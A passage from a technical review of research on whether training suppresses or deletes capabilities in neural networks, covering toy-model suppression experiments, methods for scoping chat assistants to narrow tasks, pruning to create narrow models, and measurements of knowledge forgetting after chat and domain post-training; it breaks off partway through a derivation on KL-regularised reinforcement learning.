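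Restoring the bias moves the cut-off but cannot change the order of the scores, so other features that raise or lower an input's score still cause mistakes. AUROC was 0.946 for distinguishing B alone from A alone, but 0.840 when other features were also present. No readout could avoid every error, because an input with A at 0.3 and no B contributes exactly the same to the hidden vector as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

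The recovery also did not depend on A and B having opposite directions. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment at 15 angles between A and B, down to a right angle, and the restored AUROC stayed between 0.810 and 0.817. The shared axis explains why deleting B damages A, but the threshold can hide B's score without a shared axis. The finding is that the suppressed score still distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. The survival of B's contribution to the hidden vector is not a finding, because freezing the encoder guaranteed it.

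### When the encoder trains as well

Developers usually don't freeze a language model's early layers when they fine-tune it, so the runs with a trainable encoder are more relevant. Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression in 30 networks with opposite directions, letting the encoder learn at different fractions of the decoder's learning rate.

| Encoder's learning rate, relative to decoder's | Length of B's direction | Linear probe for B (AUROC) | Error on the other 15 outputs |
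|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.0228 |
| 0.01 | 0.1623 | 0.806 | 0.0198 |
| 0.1 | 0.0126 | 0.528 | 0.0166 |
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.0152 |

At equal learning rates, B's contribution shrank to about 1% of its original size, and a linear probe of the hidden vector could barely detect B. Restoring the saved bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. Lowering the encoder's learning rate tenfold did not prevent this loss. B also weakened in networks where A and B started at right angles, so the weakening doesn't require a shared axis.

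The error on the other 15 outputs fell mostly because the encoder, which had been frozen, was now being trained. When the encoder trained without a penalty on B, that error was 0.0165 and the probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.784, though results varied widely between networks.

### Why training the other outputs weakens B

The penalty acts on B's output, so it seems the likely cause of the loss. To check, Samanta and colleagues took the 30 networks already suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder and trained three copies of each for 5,000 steps. One copy learned to reconstruct only the other 15 features, with no loss term for B's output. The second did the same, but B was always zero in its inputs. The third trained only on B's output. The table also gives results from a probe made of many small decision trees, which can detect nonlinear patterns. These results are shown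 with and without a little random noise added to the hidden vector.

| Training after suppression | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 15 outputs, B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other 15 outputs, B absent from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

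Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B almost completely, while training B's own output did little damage. The reason is interference. B is independent of the other features, so it can't help to predict them, but its contribution to the shared hidden vector disturbs their scores. If *v* is B's direction in the hidden space, its cost to the other outputs is

*L*(*v*) = *L*(0) + (*σ*²/16) *v*<sup>T</sup>*Hv*

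where *σ*² is the variance of B's value and the matrix *H* measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Gradient descent reduces this cost by shrinking *v*, and it shrinks fastest in the directions to which the other outputs respond most. A part of *v* that doesn't affect them stays as it was. The formula assumes that B is independent of the other features and that the rest of the network stays fixed. If B were correlated with them, its contribution could help to predict them, and training might preserve some of it.

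When B was absent from the inputs, the encoder weights that carry it received no gradient and stayed at 0.2000. The linear probe's score still fell to 0.702, because the directions of the other features had moved and now obscured B more.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different toy model. Features that are absent from a new task receive no gradient, whereas features that are present but useless for the task tend to fade or overlap more with others. However, *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) found that the most vulnerable features in its small networks were both heavily overlapped and weakly represented, while strongly represented ones could withstand the overlap.

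These results also help explain why Luo and colleagues saw slow, random decay where Samanta and colleagues saw a steady push. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on sequences that contained none of the excluded rules, which resembles the copies trained without B. If the same holds in larger models, narrow training on data that never mentions a subject should damage knowledge of it less than training on data in which the subject keeps appearing but never helps with the answer. The protection would be incomplete, because weight decay would still erode unused features, as it did for Luo and colleagues, and Masip and colleagues found some forgetting in deeper networks even when two tasks share no features.

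### What the stronger probe still detects

After suppression, the tree probe scored 0.718 while the linear probe was close to chance, so B had not disappeared entirely. But adding noise at 10% of the hidden vector's usual size reduced the tree probe's score to 0.506. Before suppression, the same noise had lowered it only from 0.931 to 0.915.

Much of the remaining trace probably exists because the setting is artificially precise. About 21% of inputs contain none of the other 15 features. For these inputs, the hidden vector is exactly zero if B is absent and very slightly nonzero if B is present. A detector that could recognise only these two cases would have an AUROC of about 0.68. In a large network, where many features are active at once, such a faint trace might be of little use. Samanta and colleagues did not run a relearning test, so we can't tell from their results whether B was deleted,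 though its representation was at least severely weakened.

### Deeper and smoother networks

In a variant with an extra trainable layer between the frozen encoder and the output, suppression lowered AUROC from 0.787 to 0.509, and restoring the bias raised it only to 0.538. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688, and the remaining loss came from changes in the extra layer. This variant is more like a language model than the original network is, because most of a language model's layers sit between its input and its output.

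Another variant replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that lets small negative values through. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the output still distinguished inputs with B from those without it almost as well as before (AUROC 0.851, down from 0.853). Restoring the bias made the output larger without improving detection.

Samanta and colleagues also raised an output bias in a tiny transformer they had trained to avoid one token, and the token's average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They don't count this as recovery, because raising a token's bias always increases its probability, whatever the network encodes, and they did not test inputs where the token did not belong. They say their study does not establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. Testing that would require a well-trained model, inputs with and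 without the target, and a measure of the damage to everything else.

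## Assistants trained to answer only a few kinds of request

A firm that turns a general chat model into a customer-service assistant wants it to keep a few skills and decline everything else. This is nearly the reverse of what Samanta and colleagues did when they silenced one output out of sixteen and tried to leave the others alone. Developers call it scoping, and one reason they do it is that shopping assistants have ended up giving customers advice on writing code. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study that first appeared in October 2024, compared several ways of scoping models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the methods made the models refuse familiar kinds of off-topic request almost every time. Refusal rates for unfamiliar kinds varied far more. The refusal rates don't show whether the models could still have answered.

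### Two meanings of a narrow model

Yunis and colleagues define scoping as a function. Let *D* be the set of relevant requests, such as questions about electricity bills, and let ⊥ stand for a refusal. A scoped model *f* should satisfy

*f*(*q*) = an ordinary reply if *q* is in *D*, and *f*(*q*) = ⊥ otherwise

The model must also answer requests in *D* as well as it did before. A scoped model should decline nearly all requests, whereas a model trained to refuse for safety should decline only a few.

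The definition does not cover what the model could do with a request it declines, so a network that works out the answer to a physics question and then refuses meets it as well as a network that has no knowledge of physics. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a stricter definition. Passive scoping makes a model generally incapable of anything except its task, because it has forgotten the rest or never learned it. Active scoping makes it incapable of a specific list of undesirable things. Both require a capability to be absent, and a refusal does not show that it is.

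### The prompts

Yunis and colleagues took most of their prompts from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions and worked examples. They grouped the tasks into seven categories: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic language, summarisation, text completion, story composition, dialogue generation, and program execution (computing the result of a described function). They added three more categories for question answering, school-level maths problems from GSM8k, and general requests from Alpaca, such as writing a recipe.

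For each experiment they chose some categories to permit (the accept set) and some to refuse (the reject set), usually with 2,048 training prompts in each. They then tested the model on new prompts from every category. This section calls an off-topic request familiar if its category was in the reject set and unfamiliar if it was in neither set. Unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) requests matter most in practice, because no developer can list everything a customer might ask.

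The three models were Mistral-7B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All three had already been through chat training and followed instructions well, so scoping was a further round of post-training.

### Five ways to make a model refuse

The simplest method is a system prompt, an instruction placed before every request. The instruction was to answer only requests related to, for example, sentiment analysis and to reply "I cannot answer that." to everything else. The other methods also used this instruction, in both training and testing.

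Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to give the dataset's answer to permitted requests and the fixed refusal to the rest, with equal weight on the two. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The preferred answer was the real one for permitted requests and the refusal for off-topic ones. DPO therefore directly lowers the probability of the correct answer to an off-topic request, whereas fine-tuning lowers it only by making the refusal more probable.

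For the probe, Yunis and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained a small classifier, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to separate permitted requests from off-topic ones. Its input was the model's activations, averaged over all prompt positions except the first, where activations are unusually large, and then concatenated across layers. The classifier acts as a gate, and the model replies as usual to requests that pass.

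The last method, Circuit Breakers, came from earlier work on dangerous requests. It trains on the representations instead of the words. Let *h*<sub>0</sub>(*q*) be the original model's activity at a chosen layer for the request *q*, and *h*(*q*) the activity of the model in training. The two parts of the loss are

‖*h*(*q*) − *h*<sub>0</sub>(*q*)‖² for permitted requests, and max(0, cos(*h*(*q*), *h*<sub>0</sub>(*q*))) for off-topic ones

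The first part keeps the activity for permitted requests where it was. The second is zero once the new activity for an off-topic request is at right angles to the old, so training pushes the request's representation away from its original position. Later layers then receive activity they were not trained to process, and the reply usually becomes incoherent. Yunis and colleagues asked a model they had restricted in this way to sentiment analysis for a letter to its younger self, and it produced little more than "words" and "TV" over and over. They count such output as a refusal, along with replies that open with a phrase like "I cannot".

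The paper also tests fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers. Every method except the system prompt and the probe trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

### How often the models refused

The most complete results are for Mistral in two settings. In one, the model had to accept six categories of classification and writing, and its refusal examples came from program execution and maths problems. The other setting swapped these two groups. In both, question answering and Alpaca were the unfamiliar requests.

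| Classification and generation permitted | Permitted requests refused | Familiar off-topic refused | Unfamiliar off-topic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

| Maths and programming permitted | Permitted requests refused | Familiar off-topic refused | Unfamiliar off-topic refused |
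|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference optimisation | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

The fine-tuned model refused nearly every off-topic request of the kinds it had been trained to refuse, but when classification and generation were permitted, it failed to refuse 72% of other off-topic requests. The model without fine-tuning did better with the same system prompt. Training with only two kinds of refusal example evidently weakened the model's response to the general instruction to refuse everything else.

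Some of these responses may not be lapses, because a model allowed to write stories and dialogue could reasonably treat many of Alpaca's general requests as permitted. The boundary is clearer when only maths and programming are permitted. The results also vary widely around the averages, with a reported spread of 16 points around 28% for fine-tuning and 23 points around 79% for Circuit Breakers.

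However, Yunis and colleagues scored the quality of replies only on permitted tasks. The 72% therefore shows that the fine-tuned model attempted most unfamiliar requests, but not whether it handled them as well as it had before.

The probe is the most useful row for judging whether restriction deletes capabilities. It refused 91% and 93% of unfamiliar requests without changing any of the language model's weights, so all of the model's capabilities are intact. A developer who saw only the refusal rates could not tell this system from one that had lost every capability outside its scope.

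### What the refusals cost

A stricter method often refuses requests it should accept. The probe wrongly refused 19% of permitted requests in the first setting, against 1% for fine-tuning. At those rates, if an assistant received 950 on-topic requests and 50 of an unfamiliar off-topic kind, the probe would refuse about 180 of the on-topic requests and accept four or five of the off-topic ones. The fine-tuned model would refuse about 10 and accept 36. The fine-tuned model is probably the better product for an electricity company, although it is much less narrow.

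Fine-tuning also gave better results on the permitted tasks. Yunis and colleagues scored classification tasks by accuracy and most others by overlap with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. When classification and generation were permitted, the average score was 0.46 after fine-tuning, 0.25 with the system prompt alone and 0.25 with Circuit Breakers. When maths and programming were permitted, the averages were 0.26, 0.15 and 0.14. The Circuit Breakers loss trains the model to keep its original behaviour on permitted requests, so it also preserved the original model's mistakes. These included refusing 10% and 16% of permitted requests, respectively, because of the system prompt.

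Combining fine-tuning with Circuit Breakers kept the higher task scores but did not reliably combine the refusal rates. In the maths setting, the combination refused 26% of permitted requests, more than either method alone. Circuit Breakers was also hard to tune, because the best layers to target differed between models and a small change in the number of training steps could greatly change the results. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied refusal examples are hard to get.

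### More varied refusal examples

To test how much variety in the refusals matters, the researchers permitted one category of request and added categories to the reject set one at a time, keeping the total at 2,048 refusal prompts. Circuit Breakers did relatively better when the refusals came from few categories, and fine-tuning became much stronger as the number of categories grew. The total number of prompts mattered less, and most methods worked quite well with as few as 128.

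The fine-tuning objective explains why variety in the refusal examples would matter. If every refusal example is a summarisation task, a model can reach a low loss either by refusing summaries or by refusing everything except sentiment analysis. The two rules differ on other requests, such as a request for a story, but the training data do not include those. Each added category of refusal eliminates some of the narrower rules. The results for the two settings in the tables fit this account. Fine-tuned models refused 28% of unfamiliar requests after training on two categories of refusal and 52% after training on six, though the permitted tasks also changed between the settings.

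Yunis and colleagues got the same kind of result with finer boundaries, such as permitting only news summaries and refusing all others. Every trained method did well when the refusal examples included the neighbouring tasks, but some, including fine-tuning, did worse when they didn't.

Adding story writing to the reject set teaches the model a wider rule about when to say "I cannot answer that." Every refused story request is paired with that same sentence in training, and learning to produce it does not require the network to lose what it knows about stories. A higher refusal rate in these experiments is therefore not a sign of more forgetting.

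### Where in the prompt the representations changed

Yunis and colleagues also compared Mistral's internal activity before and after training. For each token at each layer, they measured the cosine distance between the original and new representations, which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. They then averaged these distances over many prompts, lined up at their last token.

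Fine-tuning and preference optimisation changed the representations only near the end of the prompt, and for unfamiliar off-topic requests these changes were small and limited to the deeper layers. Circuit Breakers changed the representations throughout the prompt, most clearly for familiar off-topic requests and much less for unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers produced both patterns.

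Although the same LoRA correction acts at every position, the change is concentrated at the end of the prompt, probably because the model computes the first word of its reply from the last position. Refusing requires a change there, and training only on the reply creates little pressure to change earlier positions unless the last one uses them differently.

On this evidence, the fine-tuned model still processes an off-topic request much as the original did and shifts towards a refusal just before it replies. This resembles the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in their small transformers, and it suggests that fine-tuning suppressed the excluded capabilities rather than deleting them. It would also explain why unfamiliar requests get past the restriction. If the refusal depends on a late step that detects certain kinds of request, the model handles any request that step misses as it did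 before fine-tuning.

However, cosine distance can mislead in both directions, and a small distance can hide a real loss. If the part of a representation that encodes a skill makes up a fraction *s* of its squared length, removing that part leaves a cosine similarity of √(1 − *s*), which is still 0.995 for a skill that accounts for 1%. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, reports something similar in real models. The cosine similarity between a model's activity before and after fine-tuning stayed very high, but a sparse autoencoder, which represents activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, showed that the features had diverged significantly. The unchanged middle of the prompt in Yunis and colleagues' comparison is therefore weaker evidence that capabilities survived than it first appears.

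A representation can also move a large distance without losing any information. For example, rotating the two-number representation (3, 1) by a quarter of a circle gives (−1, 3). The two are at right angles, so the distance is 1 and the off-topic part of the Circuit Breakers loss is zero, but rotating back recovers (3, 1) exactly. The same method works for any even number of dimensions, by rotating them in pairs. A network that did this to every off-topic request would satisfy the training objective perfectly and keep all the information.

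Nobody has shown that Circuit Breakers preserves all the information in the representations it changes, and it may well destroy some. In these experiments it trained corrections only in Mistral's first 20 layers, with layers 10 and 20 as targets, and left the last 12 unchanged. The garbled replies therefore come at least partly from intact layers that received scrambled input. The loss rewards moving the representations, so finding changes throughout the prompt shows that training succeeded at moving them, but gives little evidence about whether the model could still use what they encode.

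### Looking for a test of deletion

The obvious next experiment is to retrain a scoped model on a category it had learned to refuse and measure how quickly it relearns. Yunis and colleagues did not run this test, so their study can't show that any method deleted a capability. A fair control would be hard to build at this scale because it would have to be a Mistral model that had never seen a story or a summary. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a chat assistant scoped in this way.

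Later work has mostly studied refusals. *Steering to Say No* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text, and its main measure is the refusal rate on out-of-scope questions. Its method, which steers the model's activity, produced more refusals than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 settings. Steering doesn't change the weights, so here too there is less reason to think that the method with more refusals removed any capabilities. Hernandez argues in a 2025 graduate thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, that few researchers have tried to restrict everything outside a stated purpose by editing a trained model's weights or activity. In the thesis, filters built from sparse autoencoders worked better than LoRA fine-tuning and prompting, but left room for improvement.

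Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, start from the claim that a model retains its underlying capability after alignment training, output filtering and steering, because the relevant computations remain encoded in its weights. They offer this as an argument for their own design and not as a measurement. Their design replaces a weight matrix *W* with a product of two thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, and gives the developer a dial *g*:

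*W*(*g*) = *B*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub>*A*<sub>2</sub> + … + *B*<sub>*g*</sub>*A*<sub>*g*</sub>

Here *B*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th column of *B* and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> the *i*-th row of *A*. A low setting uses only the first few terms, which limits what the layer can compute, and the highest setting restores the full model. Each training step optimises the model at the full setting and at one lower setting chosen at random, so that it still works when the developer lowers the setting.

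At a low setting the network is less capable than before, which goes further than a learned refusal. But the developer can restore the missing terms for the next request, so the capability is deliberately suppressed. If a developer released only the first few terms, the files would not contain the rest. Tests would still be needed to show whether the excluded skills were gone too, because the released terms might encode enough of them for the model to relearn them quickly.

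*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) comes closest to testing whether deliberately narrowing a network deletes its other skills, although the network is tiny. Each input has 6 control bits and 18 task bits, with three task bits assigned to each control bit. When one control bit is on, the network must say whether that bit's three task bits contain an odd number of ones. When three control bits are on, it must say whether their nine task bits together contain an odd number of ones. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two of these nine-bit skills, which use separate control bits, and on the simpler skills that make them up. They then tried to keep one nine-bit skill and remove the other.

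The researchers pruned the network by removing the neurons that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep. Accuracy on that skill dropped quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training restored it. That is too few steps to learn a nine-bit skill from its examples alone, so a recovery means that pruning had left part of the mechanism in place. For the same reason, brief retraining can test whether any of the skill they wanted to remove is left. After pruning as far as they could without permanently losing the first skill, they could often still recover some of the second. The result depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks the two skills were separate enough that pruning for one removed the other.

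A different procedure worked better. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network for another 10,000 steps on the skill they wanted to keep, with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

*R* = Σ<sub>neurons</sub> √(sum of the squares of that neuron's weights)

After this, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The form of the penalty helps explain why. Ordinary fine-tuning puts no direct pressure on weights that the new task doesn't use, and ordinary weight decay pulls on them less as they shrink. This penalty pulls on a neuron's weights with the same total strength however small they become, so the weights of a neuron that the kept skill doesn't need can reach zero.

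These networks' failure to recover is good evidence of deletion, but Michaud and colleagues retrained them for a fixed number of steps and did not run a full relearning test comparing them with a fresh network.

Michaud and colleagues also narrowed a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predicting Python code. Pruning neurons raised its loss sharply, but a little more training on Python brought the loss back down. After that extra training, pruning neurons at random worked about as well as pruning those that seemed least important for Python. If the Python skill is spread that widely, the model's other skills probably are too, so removing some of the neurons may leave much of each skill intact. The researchers did not measure how the pruned models performed on anything except Python.

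## What ordinary chat training leaves of pretrained knowledge

Few developers narrow a model as sharply as Michaud and colleagues did. Most train a base model to chat and hope that it keeps everything else it learned. Several publish both versions, so researchers can ask each the same questions and compare their internal activity layer by layer. In most of these comparisons, the chat model keeps the bulk of its pretrained knowledge. It is harder to tell how much it loses, because it may fail a question in one format that it could still answer in another.

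### Facts and the signal for truth

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their developers' finished chat models and with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They examined where each network stores facts, how it represents truth and refusal, and what determines its confidence.

To locate facts in the network, they used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had the model label each one TRUE or FALSE. They recorded the network's activity on the true statement. Then they ran the false one with its activity at a single layer and token replaced by the recorded activity, and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the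 network holds the information that determines its answer. For Llama, the maps of the base and chat models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

The method itself produces some of that agreement. No information about Paris can appear before the word "Paris" does, and the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing. The maps also show where information is, but not how much there is, so a chat model that had lost one fact in ten could produce much the same map.

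In a second experiment, Du and colleagues copied activity between the two models. Activity from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that the old representations of facts still work after post-training, which also develops new ones. However, the copied activity may itself contain the fact, so the result is good evidence that the chat model's later layers can still use facts in the old form, but weaker evidence that its earlier layers still supply all of them.

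For truthfulness, the researchers averaged a layer's activity over true statements and over false ones, then took the difference. This gives a direction in activity space that can serve as a linear probe for whether the model treats a statement as true. They trained the probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On statements about cities, a probe built from the Llama chat model classified that model's activity with 94.7% accuracy, and a probe built from the base model classified the same activity with 95.9% accuracy. The two probes' accuracies differed by at most four percentage points on each of the six sets.

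Adding the direction to the model's activity, or subtracting it, can also flip the model's answer between TRUE and FALSE. On the city statements, the chat model's direction produced 88% of the largest possible swing and the base model's direction 90%. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the chat model still uses the signal learned in pretraining.

Du and colleagues dropped one model from the truthfulness tests, the Mistral model with only supervised fine-tuning, because it performed at chance on these statements. That was reasonable for comparing directions, but it removed the case in which fine-tuning may have done the most damage.

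### Refusal and confidence

Refusal did not carry over in the same way. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from its activity on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had very low similarity to the directions of both chat-trained models. Adding the finished Llama chat model's own direction to its activity made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

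The paper describes this as limited transfer, though the amount varies. In the Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning, the base model's direction produced refusals on 85% of harmless requests. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, so pretraining had already taught a little of the behaviour. Chat training seems to have taught most of the rest, which fits Yunis and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning for refusal mainly changes a late step in the computation.

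Chat models also differ from base models in how much probability they put on their preferred next token. One possible explanation was entropy neurons, units in the last layer that have large weights but barely affect which token ranks first. Instead, they spread or concentrate the probabilities. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in the base and post-trained models, and concluded that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. They compared weights, though, so the same neurons could still fire more or less strongly after chat training.

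### Why an average hides forgotten questions

Du and colleagues averaged their results over many statements, so they could not see whether a model lost particular facts. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) instead recorded which individual questions models answered correctly before and after a stage of training, for almost 30 pairs of models. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer".

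Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly before chat training and 72 after. It might have lost 10 correct answers and gained 12, and remembering one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. The change in the average is the gains minus the losses, so it can be close to zero even when both are large.

Most of the tests were multiple choice, so some of these changes are luck. If there are *k* options and a model's accuracy is *a*, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of lucky guesses as (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). They then subtract the changes that they expect from luck:

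*F*<sub>chance</sub> = (1 − *a*<sub>before</sub>)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*<sub>after</sub>)

With four options, the correction in the example is 0.1 × 0.28, or 2.8%. It is the same in both directions, so it reduces the forgetting from 10% to 7.2% and the gains from 12% to 9.2%.

The correction probably removes too little. If training changed nothing, a model that knew 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guessed blindly at the rest would score 70% both before and after. Lucky guesses would make up 10% of the questions, and three quarters of them would go wrong the second time, so 7.5% of all questions would move from right to wrong. The formula would subtract only 3%, because it assumes that lucky guesses go wrong the second time at the overall error rate of 30%.

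Real models repeat their answers more often than blind guessers do. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains after reinforcement learning that Harmon and colleagues think left it largely unchanged. Changes of that size are probably noise, and the threshold for noise may be higher for small models, which guess on more questions.

### Losses by training method and subject

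The next table gives the corrected totals that Harmon and colleagues report for some of these models, as percentages of questions. Reasoning training teaches a model to write out its working at length before it answers.

| Training | Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
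| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill Llama 8B | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9% | 5.3% |
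| Reasoning training of a chat model, much code data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | 14.9% | 5.8% |

Instruction tuning barely changed Llama's average score, but the model stopped answering 10.8% of the questions correctly and started answering another 11.4% correctly. Larger models usually forgot less. After instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5-Coder models lost correct answers on 13.0% of the questions at 3 billion parameters and 8.4% at 32 billion.

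Harmon and colleagues call most of this forgetting low to moderate and note that earlier studies of sequential training often reported much more. Training on narrow data did the most harm. The code-trained Nemotron model lost over twice as many correct answers as it gained, whereas OpenThinker2, which was trained on a broader mixture, gained more than it lost.

The subject also matters a great deal. These are the results of instruction tuning for two models:

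| Group of tests | Llama 3.1 8B, right to wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong to right | Qwen2.5 32B, right to wrong | Qwen2.5 32B, wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% | 15.3% | 7.7% |
| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Language | 10.4% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Liberal arts | 7.6% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Maths | 7.3% | 19.3% | 4.5% | 15.9% |
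| Common sense | 6.9% | 11.2% | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% | 4.4% | 9.5% |

The names of the two worst-affected groups are misleading. "Culture" covers only two tasks: judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general facts, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The large losses in these groups don't mean Llama forgot a quarter of what it knew about the world's cultures. History, law and geography fall under liberal arts, where the losses were much smaller.

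In maths, by contrast, a large gain hides a real loss. After allowing for luck, the base Llama model could answer about 30% of the questions. Instruction tuning turned 7.3% of all the questions from right to wrong, roughly a quarter of those the model could answer before, but it also made many others solvable.

Harmon and colleagues warn that a wrong answer after training may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge that the model still has. In their checks, code-trained models given the prompts intended for chat models often put their answers inside program code, and they appeared to have lost far more knowledge than when the prompt included worked examples. Some Nemotron models answered with a number when the question required a letter. Gains after training are also ambiguous, because a chat model may simply be better at showing knowledge the base model already had.

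The prompts also differed between base and chat models. Base models received worked examples, and chat models usually did not. The examples were meant to teach the answer format, but on a task such as recommending films they may also have shown what counts as a good answer. Part of the loss under "culture" could therefore come from removing the examples rather than from chat training.

### Losses beyond factual knowledge

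A model can keep its factual knowledge and still become worse to use. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families further on legal or medical material and tested them on 30 benchmarks. The models had already been through chat training, so the results concern a second round of post-training. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, preference optimisation on 126,000, or, in some runs, one after the other.

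The leading example is an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.4%, and its score for following instructions rose by 0.7%. But its performance across languages fell by 16.4%, a loss that a developer who ran only the two standard tests would have missed.

Supervised fine-tuning on the legal data did the most damage. These are average changes for each family, relative to the original models:

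| What the tests measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Share of the relevant points covered | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Llama's performance across languages fell by 29.4%. On tasks with missing information, Llama and Gemma increasingly refused to try, and their scores fell by 17.5% and 54.9% respectively. Both became worse at keeping track of earlier turns in a conversation. Larger models did not consistently lose more or less than smaller ones.

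Some of these changes are preferences. A law firm, for example, might want shorter replies. Thede and colleagues distinguish what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions. They count multilingual performance as something a model can do, but they still measure it from replies. Luo and colleagues studied a bilingual model that stopped producing French before its French representations began to degrade, so a fall of 29.4% could be suppression, damage or both.

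Preference optimisation did much less harm than fine-tuning and could reverse some of the losses. Fine-tuning left Llama's score for following instructions 13.5% below the original, and a round of preference optimisation reduced the gap to 1.7%. Coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. This quick recovery suggests that the fine-tuned models had retained the skills, but the 126,000 further examples could also have taught some of them again. There was no control model to separate the two explanations.

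Thede and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent the losses. Replacing the legal data with general data had mixed effects. Restricting the update with LoRA, or averaging the trained weights with the original ones, protected the old capabilities but reduced the improvement on legal tasks. Averaging is also unreliable. Harmon and colleagues found that mixing a small share of the base model into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made it perform worse.

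### The ideal case for reinforcement learning

For one kind of training, theory gives a definite answer to how much of the base model's behaviour should remain. Developers who use reinforcement learning often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *q* the same probability after training, and *R* the reward. Training then tries to maximise

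E<sub>*q*</sub>[ *R*(*x*, *y*) ] − *β* · E<sub>*q*</sub>[ log( *q*(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) ) ]

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose *q* could take any value for each answer, provided that the probabilities sum to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must bring no benefit, so *R* − *β* log(*q*/*p*<sub>0</sub>) must be the same for every answer. Solving for *q* gives

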